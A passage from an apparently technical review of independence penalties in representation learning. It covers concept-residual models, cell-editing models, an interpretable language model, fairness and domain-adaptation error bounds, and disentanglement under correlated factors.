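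To fill this gap, some later methods add assumptions about how the factors produce the data, as *Mechanistic Independence* does. Others add supervision, such as pairs of images that differ in only a few factors. Concept models use labels, which determine what a "red breast" score must represent but not what else it may contain. MCPNet has no concept labels and relies on its kernel penalty instead.

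A residual channel has no labels either, so the problem Locatello and colleagues described applies to it. Mixing the residual's numbers, as in the example of size and brightness, does not change whether the residual as a whole is independent of the named concepts. A penalty may keep copies of the concepts out of the residual, but it cannot make the individual numbers meaningful.

### How a residual bypasses a concept

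Suppose a label predictor computes the score for one species as $w_c\,c+w_r\,r$, where $c$ is 1 if the breast is red and 0 otherwise, and the residual $r$ is an exact copy of $c$. If a red breast should add 4 to the score, any two weights that add up to 4 fit the training data equally well, because $c$ and $r$ always change together. But an intervention changes only $c$. With $w_c=1$ and $w_r=3$, correcting a missed red breast adds 1 to the score instead of 4, and with $w_c=0$ and $w_r=4$ it adds nothing.

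Zabounidis and colleagues tested three ways to prevent such copies. They trained the label predictor on true concept values and let the label loss change the residual but not the concept scores. This ruled out leakage into the scores, so the experiments concern only the overlap between the concepts and the residual.

The first method, whitening, joins the concept scores and the residual into one vector and transforms it so that all its numbers are uncorrelated:

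$$v'=D\Lambda^{-1/2}D^\top(v-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector, and $D$ and $\Lambda$ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. In practice, Zabounidis and colleagues approximate this in a few steps, because complete whitening can destabilise training. Whitening is the only one of the three methods that also decorrelates the named concepts from each other. The second method adds the squared covariances between concepts and residual to the loss. The third uses CLUB to estimate their mutual information and penalises that.

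The table gives accuracy after three kinds of intervention, averaged over three runs, on CIFAR-100, where the concepts are the 20 broad categories, and on the bird photographs with majority-vote concepts. The first intervention replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. The second replaces them with the concepts of a randomly chosen image, which should ruin the prediction if the model relies on its concepts. The third replaces the residual with that of a random image.

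| Data | Model | No intervention | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Covariance penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds | No residual | 75% | 99% | 2% | – |
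| Birds | Residual, no penalty | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | Whitening | 79% | 96% | 60% | 22% |
| Birds | Covariance penalty | 79% | 94% | 61% | 16% |
| Birds | Mutual-information penalty | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |

On CIFAR-100, random concepts lowered the unpenalised model's accuracy by only one point, so it hardly used the concepts it predicted. Whitening and the covariance penalty did not change this. With the mutual-information penalty, random concepts reduced accuracy to 8% and true concepts raised it to 83%. A random residual reduced accuracy to 11%, the same as that of a model without a residual, which suggests that the residual mainly carried information about the class within each category.

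The bird results show why accuracy with true concepts is not enough to establish separation. Whitening and the mutual-information penalty both gave 96% accuracy when the concepts were true. But with random concepts, the whitened model was still right 60% of the time, so its residual must have contained much of the same information as the concepts. The mutual-information penalty reduced accuracy with random concepts to 19%, still well above the 2% of a model without a residual.

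The benefit of true concepts also depends on the size of the residual. On CIFAR-100, with no penalty or the covariance penalty, the benefit peaked when the residual had about two numbers, then declined as the residual grew. With the mutual-information penalty, the benefit kept rising.

For knee X-rays, the penalty raised accuracy with true concepts from 78% to 94%, but accuracy without intervention fell from 72% to 67%. It also fell by three points on the birds, and by another three when the models used the original, noisy bird attributes. With those attributes, even the true concept values hardly improved predictions, and the penalty made the label predictor depend on concepts of little use.

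Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on five datasets, including photographs of faces, in an expanded version titled *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*. They report that the mutual-information penalty restores reliance on concepts and makes interventions more robust without reducing predictive performance. The earlier losses of three to five points suggest that avoiding a drop in performance may depend on the data and training settings.

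Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Decoupling Concept Bottleneck Model*, also separate explicit concepts from implicit ones. They prove that too little concept information can force a concept bottleneck model to distort its concepts or its label predictions. A Jensen–Shannon constraint ensures that their model scores high on the Concept Contribution Score, their own measure of interpretability. When a user corrects the label, the model uses mutual information estimates to identify which concepts were wrong.

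### Penalising reliance instead of dependence

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, argue that independence is the wrong target if the aim is to explain predictions through concepts. A residual that encodes an unlabelled wing pattern may be independent of every named concept, yet the model can base its whole prediction on it. A residual that copies the named concepts does no harm if the label predictor does not use it.

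They measure reliance directly by making each prediction twice. The first uses the input's own residual $z$, and the second uses a residual that does not depend on the input:

$$p(y\mid c,x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z),\qquad \bar p(y\mid c)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

The Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer with and without the residual. It measures how little the model uses the residual, not statistical independence, as its name suggests. To raise the score, Debot and Marra add to the training loss a divergence between the two predicted label distributions, such as total variation or a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence.

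Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their residuals, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts (the identity of each digit) determined the answer. With the penalty, models that processed the concepts with a neural network reached high accuracy while barely using the residual. In a linear model that judged whether a face looked young, the penalty shifted most of the weight from residual numbers to concepts such as "grey hair". Accuracy was 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also made models respond better to corrected concepts.

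Making the residual independent of the concepts would remove information that some models need. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear predictor cannot compute this from the concepts alone, but it can if the residual encodes "first present, second absent" and "second present, first absent". Both are functions of the named concepts, so an independence penalty would suppress them.

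Other models use the residual to select one of several logical rules, which they then apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain all the relevant information, a residual independent of them could only select a rule at random. This is a good reason not to apply an independence penalty to every design, but the problem does not arise when the label predictor can already combine the concepts freely.

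### Covariance and kernel penalties in cell models

Independence matters more in a model that edits individual cells. Measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell, so biologists cannot observe how the same cell would have looked in another tissue. *Single-Cell Concept Bottleneck Generative Models for Interpretable and Controllable Cellular Editing* (Andersson, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, scCBGM, that predicts this. Its encoder converts a cell's gene activity into named concepts $\hat c$, such as the cell type or treatment, and unnamed factors $u$. To edit a cell, the user changes a concept, keeps $u$ fixed, and decodes the result. If $u$ also encodes the concept's old value, the decoder receives contradictory information.

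The model discourages this by penalising the squared covariances between $\hat c$ and $u$. Unlike the cosine similarity penalised in earlier concept-based generative models, covariance does not require the two parts to be vectors of equal length. Andersson and colleagues also feed the concepts into every layer of the decoder so that their influence does not fade. They report that the model outperformed several existing methods at predicting unseen combinations of cells and conditions on three real datasets.

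The encoder could lower this penalty by shrinking $u$, as with HSIC and MMD. Andersson and colleagues say that passing $u$ through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, prevents this. But a ReLU sets no minimum size for $u$, and the decoder could compensate for a smaller $u$ with larger weights.

Covariance also misses nonlinear dependence, as described earlier, and this is a more serious weakness. Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, tested whether it affects edits. They simulated 240,000 cells from 150 donors, kept 20 donors out of training, and had the model predict how those donors' cells would look in the ileum, the last part of the small intestine. Each donor's profile combined 12 patterns of gene activity that all donors shared to different degrees, so the model could in principle represent a donor absent from its training data.

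In the first simulation, moving to the ileum changed gene activity by the same amount for every donor. In the second, the ileum tripled each donor's personal deviation from the average in 150 genes, so a donor with a deviation of 0.4 elsewhere would have one of 1.2 in the ileum. If $u$ stores these deviations directly, its average over all donors is zero in both tissues, so its covariance with the tissue is zero even though its spread is three times as large in the ileum. When a user edits this donor's cell from elsewhere to the ileum, $u$ still contains 0.4, and a decoder that copies it gives 0.4 instead of 1.2. To get the edit right, $u$ must store the donor's deviation in a form that does not depend on the tissue, so that the decoder can scale it.

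Traeuble and colleagues compared the covariance penalty with normalised HSIC and with the sum of the two. They measured the squared MMD between the edited cells and the donor's real ileum cells, then divided it by the same distance for a mixture of other donors' ileum cells. A ratio below 1 means the edit matched the donor better than the mixture did. The table gives the median ratio for three penalty weights.

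| What changes in the ileum | Penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity | Covariance | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Average activity | Kernel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Average activity | Both | 0.03 | 0.24 | 2.02 |
| Size of donors' deviations | Covariance | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Size of donors' deviations | Kernel | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Size of donors' deviations | Both | 0.15 | 0.21 | 2.16 |

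The covariance penalty worked well when the tissue changed the average but failed at every weight when the tissue changed the spread. The kernel penalty alone improved steadily with its weight, and combining the two gave the best results at the lowest weight. But at a weight of 5, the combination failed in both simulations, and the decoder made large changes that produced cells unlike any in the target tissue.

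A test on real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease gave a similar ranking. Traeuble and colleagues withheld all 4,100 ileum cells of one stem-cell type from the training data. They then edited 6,342 rectal cells of the same type and compared the results with the withheld cells.

| Penalty | Weight | Distance ratio | Change in output when the tissue concept changes |
|---|---|---|---|
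| Covariance | 0.5 | 0.95 | 4% |
| Covariance | 10 | 0.96 | 22% |
| Both | 10 | 0.41 | 67% |

All three ratios are below 1, but with only the covariance penalty, the edited cells were hardly closer to the target than existing cells from outside the ileum. Increasing the covariance weight twentyfold did not help, so the improvement with both penalties is unlikely to come just from a stronger penalty.

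Traeuble and colleagues recommend adding the kernel penalty, HSIC, to the covariance penalty rather than replacing covariance with it. Covariance is quick to compute and varies little between batches, whereas a batch of a few hundred cells gives only a noisy estimate of HSIC. The simulations support this recommendation at low weights, but the real-data test did not include the kernel penalty alone. The best weight for the combination was 0.5 in the simulations but 10 on the real cells, twice the weight that had ruined the simulated edits. Each result comes from a single training run, and the real data cover one group of patients and one withheld cell type.

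### A covariance penalty in a language model

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied a covariance penalty at a much larger scale. Their model, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, has about 8 billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked words. An automatic system labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. For each word or word fragment, the model divides its final internal vector $h$ into three parts:

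$$h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon .$$

The known part $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of one learned vector per named concept. The unknown part $\hat u$ is a similar sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts, and the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains of $h$. The score for each possible output word is a linear function of $h$, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. A user can see how much each named concept added to a word's score and can strengthen or suppress that concept.

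Four losses shape this division. Besides the usual language-modelling loss, a concept loss trains the known part to match the labels, and a reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to equal $h$ minus the vectors of the correct concepts. The fourth is the independence loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(n-1)}\,\big\|\Psi^\top\Phi\big\|_F^2,$$

where $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ contain the known and unknown parts for $n$ masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the length of each vector. The loss is zero when every number in the known part has zero covariance with every number in the unknown part.

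The gradients of the reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the network that computes $\hat u$, so the model cannot lower the independence loss by making its named concepts less accurate. For the same reason, the independence loss does not change $h$. Since the three parts must add up to $h$, anything removed from $\hat u$ moves into $\varepsilon$, where the independence loss does not apply. Random dropout of $\varepsilon$ during training discourages the model from depending on it, and the reconstruction loss helps keep it small.

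To reduce leakage into the known part, Madsen and colleagues replace the predicted concepts with the correct ones during training, at every step at first and then less often as the predictions improve.

They argue that a linear penalty suffices because the word scores are linear in the three parts. Zero covariance ensures that the known and unknown contributions to any word's score are uncorrelated. However, the unknown contribution could still be a nonlinear function of a named concept, like the variable and its square in the earlier example. Part of the concept's effect would then appear under "unknown", and changing the concept's weight would not change that part. The loss also uses the sum of all concept vectors instead of each concept separately. When there are more concepts than dimensions, individual concepts can covary with the unknown part while their effects on the sum cancel out.

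Madsen and colleagues studied how the separation changes with scale by training smaller models of different sizes, with compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. The independence loss on new text fell as compute increased, both for models that fill in masked words and for models that predict the next word. At a fixed budget, the loss depended mainly on the number of parameters, so larger models separated the two parts better than smaller models trained on more text. More text mainly improved how well each concept's vector matched words related to that concept.

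They then used the smaller models to predict the independence loss of Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 1.55, which was better than the 2.16 predicted by a formula based only on compute, but considerably worse than the 0.62 predicted by a formula based on both parameters and training text. The formula with parameters and training text had fitted the smaller models better, explaining 94% of the variation among them compared with 75% for the compute formula. Madsen and colleagues emphasise the favourable comparison, but the two together show only that separation improved with scale, at a rate that is hard to predict.

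The loss depends on the size of the vectors as well as how strongly they are related, so some of the decline could come from changes in size.

In Steerling-8B, the known and unknown parts together made up about 88% of the total size of the contributions to word scores. This includes unnamed concepts, so it does not show that people can understand 88% of a prediction.

### The case for a dependent residual

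Marcou and colleagues want the residual to depend on the concepts, so that correcting a concept updates the residual too. For each photograph, their joint normal distribution over concept and residual logits has means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_r$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. When a user corrects all the concepts to new logits $z_c$, the mean of the residual logits becomes

$$\mu_r+\Sigma_{rc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}(z_c-\mu_c).$$

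Suppose the "red breast" logit has a mean of −1, a residual logit for an unlabelled wing pattern has a mean of 0, both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. If a user corrects the "red breast" logit to 2, the mean residual logit rises to $0.6\times3=1.8$. At the mean logit, the probability of the wing pattern rises from 50% to about 86%. If the covariance were zero, the correction would leave this probability at 50%.

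The model also has to be trained to use corrected concepts, so Marcou and colleagues add a second label loss, similar to Espinosa Zarlenga's, computed with the true concepts and the updated residual. They tested the model on birds and on the AwA2 animals, with either the full set of concepts or a much smaller one. The table shows accuracy before any correction.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
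|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary concepts, no residual | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Jointly normal concepts, no residual | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Jointly normal concepts and residual | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With few concepts, the residual raised accuracy by 19 points on the birds and 23 on the animals. Correcting all 22 bird concepts increased accuracy to over 90%, whereas a linear classifier given only the same true concepts reached 84.9%. The residual therefore added useful information, and the model still responded to corrections. The model also did better than concept embeddings when users corrected only a few concepts.

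Marcou and colleagues did not compare their model with one that had an independent residual, so these results do not show that the dependence was responsible. The extra label loss clearly mattered. With 500 residual numbers, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy without this loss, even though the model could still learn covariances between concepts and residual. Adding the loss made corrections work about as well as they did with 20 residual numbers. Correcting concepts can also change the final prediction when the residual is independent. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Zabounidis and colleagues, supplying the true concepts raised accuracy from 60% to 83% under the mutual-information penalty.

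The two approaches also concern partly different kinds of dependence. Over all photographs, the covariance between concept and residual logits is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_c,z_r)=\mathbb E_x\big[\Sigma_{cr}(x)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\mu_c(x),\mu_r(x)\big).$$

The first term is the average covariance within a photograph, which describes how errors in the concept and the residual vary together. Only this kind of covariance lets a correction to the concept update the residual. The second term describes how the predicted means vary together across photographs, and it is large when the residual copies a concept. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that their model may learn the second kind of covariance without much of the first. Its residual would then duplicate the concepts but not change when someone corrects them.

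## What does independence cost when concepts are correlated?

If a concept is correlated with an attribute, a representation that is independent of the attribute cannot predict the concept perfectly. The correlation sets a minimum error that no better encoder, discriminator or optimiser can remove. Several methods therefore aim for a weaker condition, such as independence from the attribute among inputs with the same label, and each makes its own assumptions.

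### The minimum error

Suppose groups A and B are equally common, and a yes-or-no label is positive for 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The groups could be two species and the label "red breast", as in the earlier example where no score independent of the species could exceed 70% accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general rule. If the predictions are independent of the group, then

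$$\mathrm{Err}_A+\mathrm{Err}_B\;\ge\;\big|P(Y=1\mid A)-P(Y=1\mid B)\big| .$$

The proof takes a few lines. Let $r$ be the share of positive predictions, which independence makes equal in both groups. In group A, 80% of the labels are positive but only a share $r$ of the predictions are, so at least $|0.8-r|$ of the predictions must be wrong. In group B, at least $|r-0.2|$ must be wrong. Therefore

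$$\mathrm{Err}_A+\mathrm{Err}_B\;\ge\;|0.8-r|+|r-0.2|\;\ge\;0.6 .$$

The average error is at least 0.3, and accuracy is at most 70%. These limits hold however the model computes its predictions, even if the input determines the label exactly. The data-processing inequality extends them to every label predictor that receives a representation independent of the group.

A model that recognises both the label and the group can reach the limit with any $r$ from 0.2 to 0.8. The earlier example used $r=0.5$, which divides the errors equally between the groups. At $r=0.8$, the model makes no mistakes in group A and misclassifies 60% of group B. If group B is a tenth of the data, $r=0.8$ gives an overall accuracy of 94%, so it does better under a loss averaged over all inputs.

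Approximate independence lowers the minimum error only slightly. Zhao and Gordon show that one can subtract the total variation between the two groups' representations from the right-hand side. A JS of 0.01 bits allows a total variation of about 0.12, so accuracy still cannot exceed 76%. Reaching 90% accuracy requires a total variation of at least 0.4 and a JS of at least 0.12 bits.

Zhao and Gordon also trained a network on data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, with a discriminator trained to recover gender. In these data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned that much, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

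| Penalty weight | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Difference in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The theorem does not explain why the errors rose with the penalty. Without any penalty, the two errors already added up to 27.5%, above the 19.7% minimum that full independence requires. That minimum is most relevant when a model would otherwise be nearly perfect. A penalty weight of 5 removed most of the difference in predictions and added only 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points and hardly changed the predictions' dependence on gender.

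Numerical targets have a similar limit. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021) proves that the two groups' mean absolute errors must add up to at least the Wasserstein distance between their target distributions. If one group's values are 10 points higher throughout, the errors must add up to at least 10.

### Why aligning two domains can raise the target error

The same conflict arises when the two groups are a labelled source domain and an unlabelled target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, express the minimum error in terms of JS:

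$$\epsilon_S+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)}-\sqrt{\mathrm{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)}\Big)^2 .$$

Here $\epsilon_S$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors in the two domains, $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ the true labels, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ the representations. The result holds when the labels are binary and determined by the input, a single label predictor serves both domains, and the first square root is at least as large as the second. The limit applies even if each domain has its own encoder. JS is in bits because the proof relies on JS being no larger than total variation. The formula also holds with natural logarithms, but the guaranteed error is then about 31% smaller.

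If 80% of source labels and 20% of target labels are positive, the JS divergence between the labels is 0.278 bits. With perfectly aligned representations, the formula gives a minimum of 0.139 for the sum of the source and target errors. The counting argument also applies to domains and gives a minimum of 0.6, so the JS bound is much weaker. The JS bound also requires the true JS divergence between the representations, because a discriminator's underestimate would make the minimum error look too large.

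Training has labels only for the source domain, so it reduces the source error, and the remaining error falls on the target domain. With perfect alignment and no source errors, the model must label 80% of target inputs positive, although only 20% are. At least 60% of its target predictions are then wrong, even if the same network would have transferred well without alignment. This forced error is small when the label shares are close. In Xu and colleagues' example, where 19% and 17% of birds are mainly brown, the source and target errors must sum to at least 0.02, and their relaxed alignment can allow for the difference.

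Alignment can still do harm when label shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies both domains perfectly. An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so the JS between them is zero. But the positive inputs are now in the upper half of that range for the source and in the lower half for the target. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the error rates in the two domains always add up to 1.

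Aligned representations and a low source error guarantee a low target error if each representation value has the same label in both domains. In the example, a single rule linked inputs to labels before encoding, and aligning the representations destroyed that link.

Zhao and colleagues also used gradient reversal to transfer digit classifiers between collections with different proportions of each digit. In all four tests, target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, though overfitting to the source images could produce a similar pattern.

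*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls invariant representations "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. As its title indicates, it instead matches the domains within each class. This permits perfect predictions, but differing label shares can still cause errors. Suppose 80% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs are positive. In both domains, a representation reveals the class of 70% of the inputs in each class and takes the same uninformative value for the rest. A classifier trained on the source predicts "positive" for that value, which is wrong for 6% of source inputs but 24% of target inputs. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) accordingly bounds the target error with separate JS terms for the label shares and the differences within classes.

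### Disentangling correlated factors

This problem arose in research on disentanglement without labels when researchers began using datasets with correlated factors. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) trained 4,260 models, most of them on images in which they had made two factors correlated. For example, larger objects appeared mostly at larger viewing angles.

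They proved that a model whose code numbers are independent can match the distribution of such images only if it mixes the factors. A disentangled model would generate large objects at small angles far more often than they occur in the data, and so fit the data less well. In practice, one code number typically encoded size and angle increasing together, and another encoded deviations from that trend.

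Träuble and colleagues scored how hard it was to separate each pair of factors. With the strongest correlation, the score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for uncorrelated pairs. The score for size and angle fell to 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.08 with none. The effect was much smaller on two other datasets, at 0.17 against 0.13 and 0.20 against 0.16.

A few labels undid much of the mixing. Replacing the two mixed numbers with a linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave perfect disentanglement at every correlation strength.

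Labels do not help if the penalty still enforces independence. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) prove in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two attributes are dependent and their representations are independent, at least one representation must lose information about its attribute. If each representation determined its own attribute, by the data-processing inequality the representations would share at least as much information as the dependent attributes do, and so could not be independent.

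### Conditional penalties

Funke and colleagues penalise dependence only among inputs with the same attribute value. With $s_k$ for an attribute, $z_k$ for its representation and $z_{-k}$ for all the other representations, they add

$$\sum_k I(z_k;z_{-k}\mid s_k)$$

to the ordinary prediction loss. In a simple test, they predicted two numbers with a correlation of 0.8 from a noisy measurement of each. The table shows how much of the variation the predictions explained.

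| Penalty | Correlation of 0.8, as in training | No correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Marginal | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Without a penalty, the best estimate of the first number is 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other measurement. Including the other measurement compensates for noise while the correlation lasts. The marginal penalty makes the model subtract 0.46 times the other measurement to cancel the correlation, and the predictions become much worse. With the conditional penalty, each estimate uses only its own measurement, which loses one point while the correlation holds and gains more than three when it disappears.

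Funke and colleagues' conditional method for neural networks uses a discriminator and shuffles representations only among inputs with the same attribute value. They tested it on photographs of faces, selected so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. The ordinary classifier failed on 49% of the men who were not smiling, and the conditional method failed on 25%. The marginal penalty led to poor accuracy on new photographs with the same correlation as the training set.

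The method needs attribute labels, though not for every photograph, and works only for attributes with separate categories. It takes more computation as the number of attributes and values grows. The 112 yes-or-no bird concepts, for example, would require shuffling 224 cases at each training step. Someone must also decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore, because a correlation that will persist is useful evidence.

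Hwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Enforcing Conditional Independence for Fair Representation Learning and Causal Image Generation*, express conditional independence through two JS divergences. Let $v$ be a representation, $y$ the target label and $s$ a sensitive attribute. For each real triple $(s,v,y)$ they make a fake one, $(s,v',y)$, by taking $v'$ from a random input in the batch with the same label. The constraint is

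$$\mathrm{JS}\big(p(v,y),\,q(v',y)\big)=\mathrm{JS}\big(p(s,v,y),\,q(s,v',y)\big),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real examples and $q$ that of fake ones. One discriminator tries to tell real from fake using the representation and label, and a second also receives the sensitive attribute. By the chain rule, the right-hand side exceeds the left by the information that $s$ adds about whether a triple is real. In a fake triple, $s$ has no connection with $v'$ beyond their shared label. If $s$ does not help to detect fakes, the real representation must have no further connection with it either.

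The fake representations need not follow the real distribution exactly, but they must cover the same range of values. Otherwise, the first discriminator could already recognise every fake, and $s$ would add nothing even if the representation encoded it. Because the encoder minimises the squared difference between the two discriminators' objectives, it can also lower the penalty by misleading the second discriminator, as in ordinary adversarial training.

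Hwa and colleagues tested the method on 1,270 photographs of faces, predicting sex with skin type as the sensitive attribute. They compared it with several others, including two that aim for marginal independence. The middle column gives the average difference in true positive rates between skin types. Distance correlation is zero when two variables are independent.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference between skin types | Squared distance correlation with skin type |
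|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.0% | 11.5 points | 0.326 |
| Marginal, mutual information | 88.8% | 8.4 points | 0.022 |
| Marginal, adversary based on correlation | 94.8% | 5.3 points | 0.170 |
| Conditional, two discriminators | 96.6% | 5.0 points | 0.076 |

Accuracy was highest with the conditional method and lowest with the method that removed the most dependence, as one would expect if skin type and sex were correlated in the sample. The difference between 5.0 and 5.3 points is well within the variation between runs. In a separate test on artificial images, training became unstable at large penalty weights.

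Oda's conditional JS discrepancy also compares two discriminators, but as a measurement on held-out data instead of a training loss. Applied to a concept $C$, its representation $Z$ and a group $A$, it is

$$I(A;Z\mid C)=\mathrm{CE}(A\mid C)-\mathrm{CE}(A\mid C,Z),$$

where each CE is the lowest cross-entropy that a discriminator with those inputs can achieve. Real discriminators have a higher loss. Oda proves that the estimate can be too high by at most the first discriminator's excess loss, and too low by at most the second's. For a yes-or-no concept, the first discriminator needs only a table of how common each group is at each concept value, so its excess loss is close to zero. A clearly positive result is therefore good evidence of leakage, whereas a result near zero may only mean that the second discriminator is weak.

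Conditional independence can also leave predictions less reliable for one group than for another. Applied to predictions, it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, a criterion known as equalised odds. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives in both groups. If 80% of labels are positive in the first group and 20% in the second, 97% of its positive predictions are correct in the first group but only 69% in the second. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) recounts, Chouldechova proved in 2017 that no imperfect yes-or-no classifier can equalise both the error rates and the reliability of its predictions when the groups have different shares of positive labels.

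### Factorised support

Another approach allows any correlation, provided that every combination of values remains possible. In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass but can stand on sand. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur. It is factorised if any value of one variable can occur with any value of the others, however rarely. Independent variables always have factorised support, and dependent ones can too.

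The penalty takes each pair of code numbers, lists all combinations of the values in a batch, and finds the combination farthest from any real input:

$$\sum_{i<j}\;\max_{u\in Z_i\times Z_j}\;\min_{u'\in Z_{ij}}\,d(u,u') .$$

Here $Z_i$ contains the batch's values of number $i$, $Z_{ij}$ contains its actual pairs of values of numbers $i$ and $j$, and $d$ is the distance between two points. If a batch contains the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the missing combination (1, 0) is a distance of 1 from the nearest actual pair, so the penalty is 1. A single input at (1, 0) would reduce it to zero, so the penalty is sensitive to batch size. If one combination makes up 0.5% of the data, a batch of 64 will miss it about 73% of the time.

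Roth and colleagues used this penalty alone and with existing methods, which penalise dependence. The table gives disentanglement scores out of 100 for generated images of coloured shapes. All tests used uncorrelated images.

| Method | No correlation in training | One correlated pair | Three correlated pairs | One factor correlated with all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
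| Factorised support | 78.3 | 77.8 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with factorised support | 91.2 | 80.9 | 47.9 | 63.5 |
| β-TCVAE | 77.1 | 71.1 | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| β-TCVAE with factorised support | 85.7 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |

The support penalty improved both existing methods in every column, but strong correlations still lowered the scores considerably. The best results on this dataset combined it with an independence penalty. On a second dataset, β-TCVAE alone scored 24.0 with one correlated pair, well above 13.6 for the support penalty alone. On a third, the best settings used no independence penalty, but no method scored above 33. The experiments give clearer evidence for adding the support penalty to an independence penalty than for using it as a replacement.

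Factorised support fails for concepts that exclude each other, such as "beak longer than head" and "beak shorter than head". It also does not limit leakage. Two scores that agree 99% of the time satisfy it as long as all four combinations occur, even though each score can be predicted almost perfectly from the other.

### Functional orthogonality

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define separate factors by their effects on the data. If a function $f$ produces an image from factors $z_1,\dots,z_d$, they require

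$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}^{\!\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}=0\qquad\text{for } i\ne j .$$

Each derivative describes how every pixel changes when one factor increases slightly. The condition holds, for example, if two factors change different pixels. It does not depend on how often the factors occur together, so they may be correlated.

Orthogonality alone does not identify the factors. Suppose size $a$ and brightness $b$ both range from 0 to 1 and have orthogonal effects of equal strength. The mixtures from the earlier example, $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$, also have orthogonal effects. But not every combination of the mixtures can occur, because the first reaches its maximum only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, which makes the second zero. Simon and colleagues therefore also assume that all combinations of the true factors are possible, which is again factorised support.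 With these two assumptions and some technical conditions on $f$, they prove that the data determine the factors, apart from their order and scale. The impossibility theorem by Locatello and colleagues does not apply under these assumptions.

The experiments covered 720 models trained on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Models without an orthogonality penalty fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Those with the penalty often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

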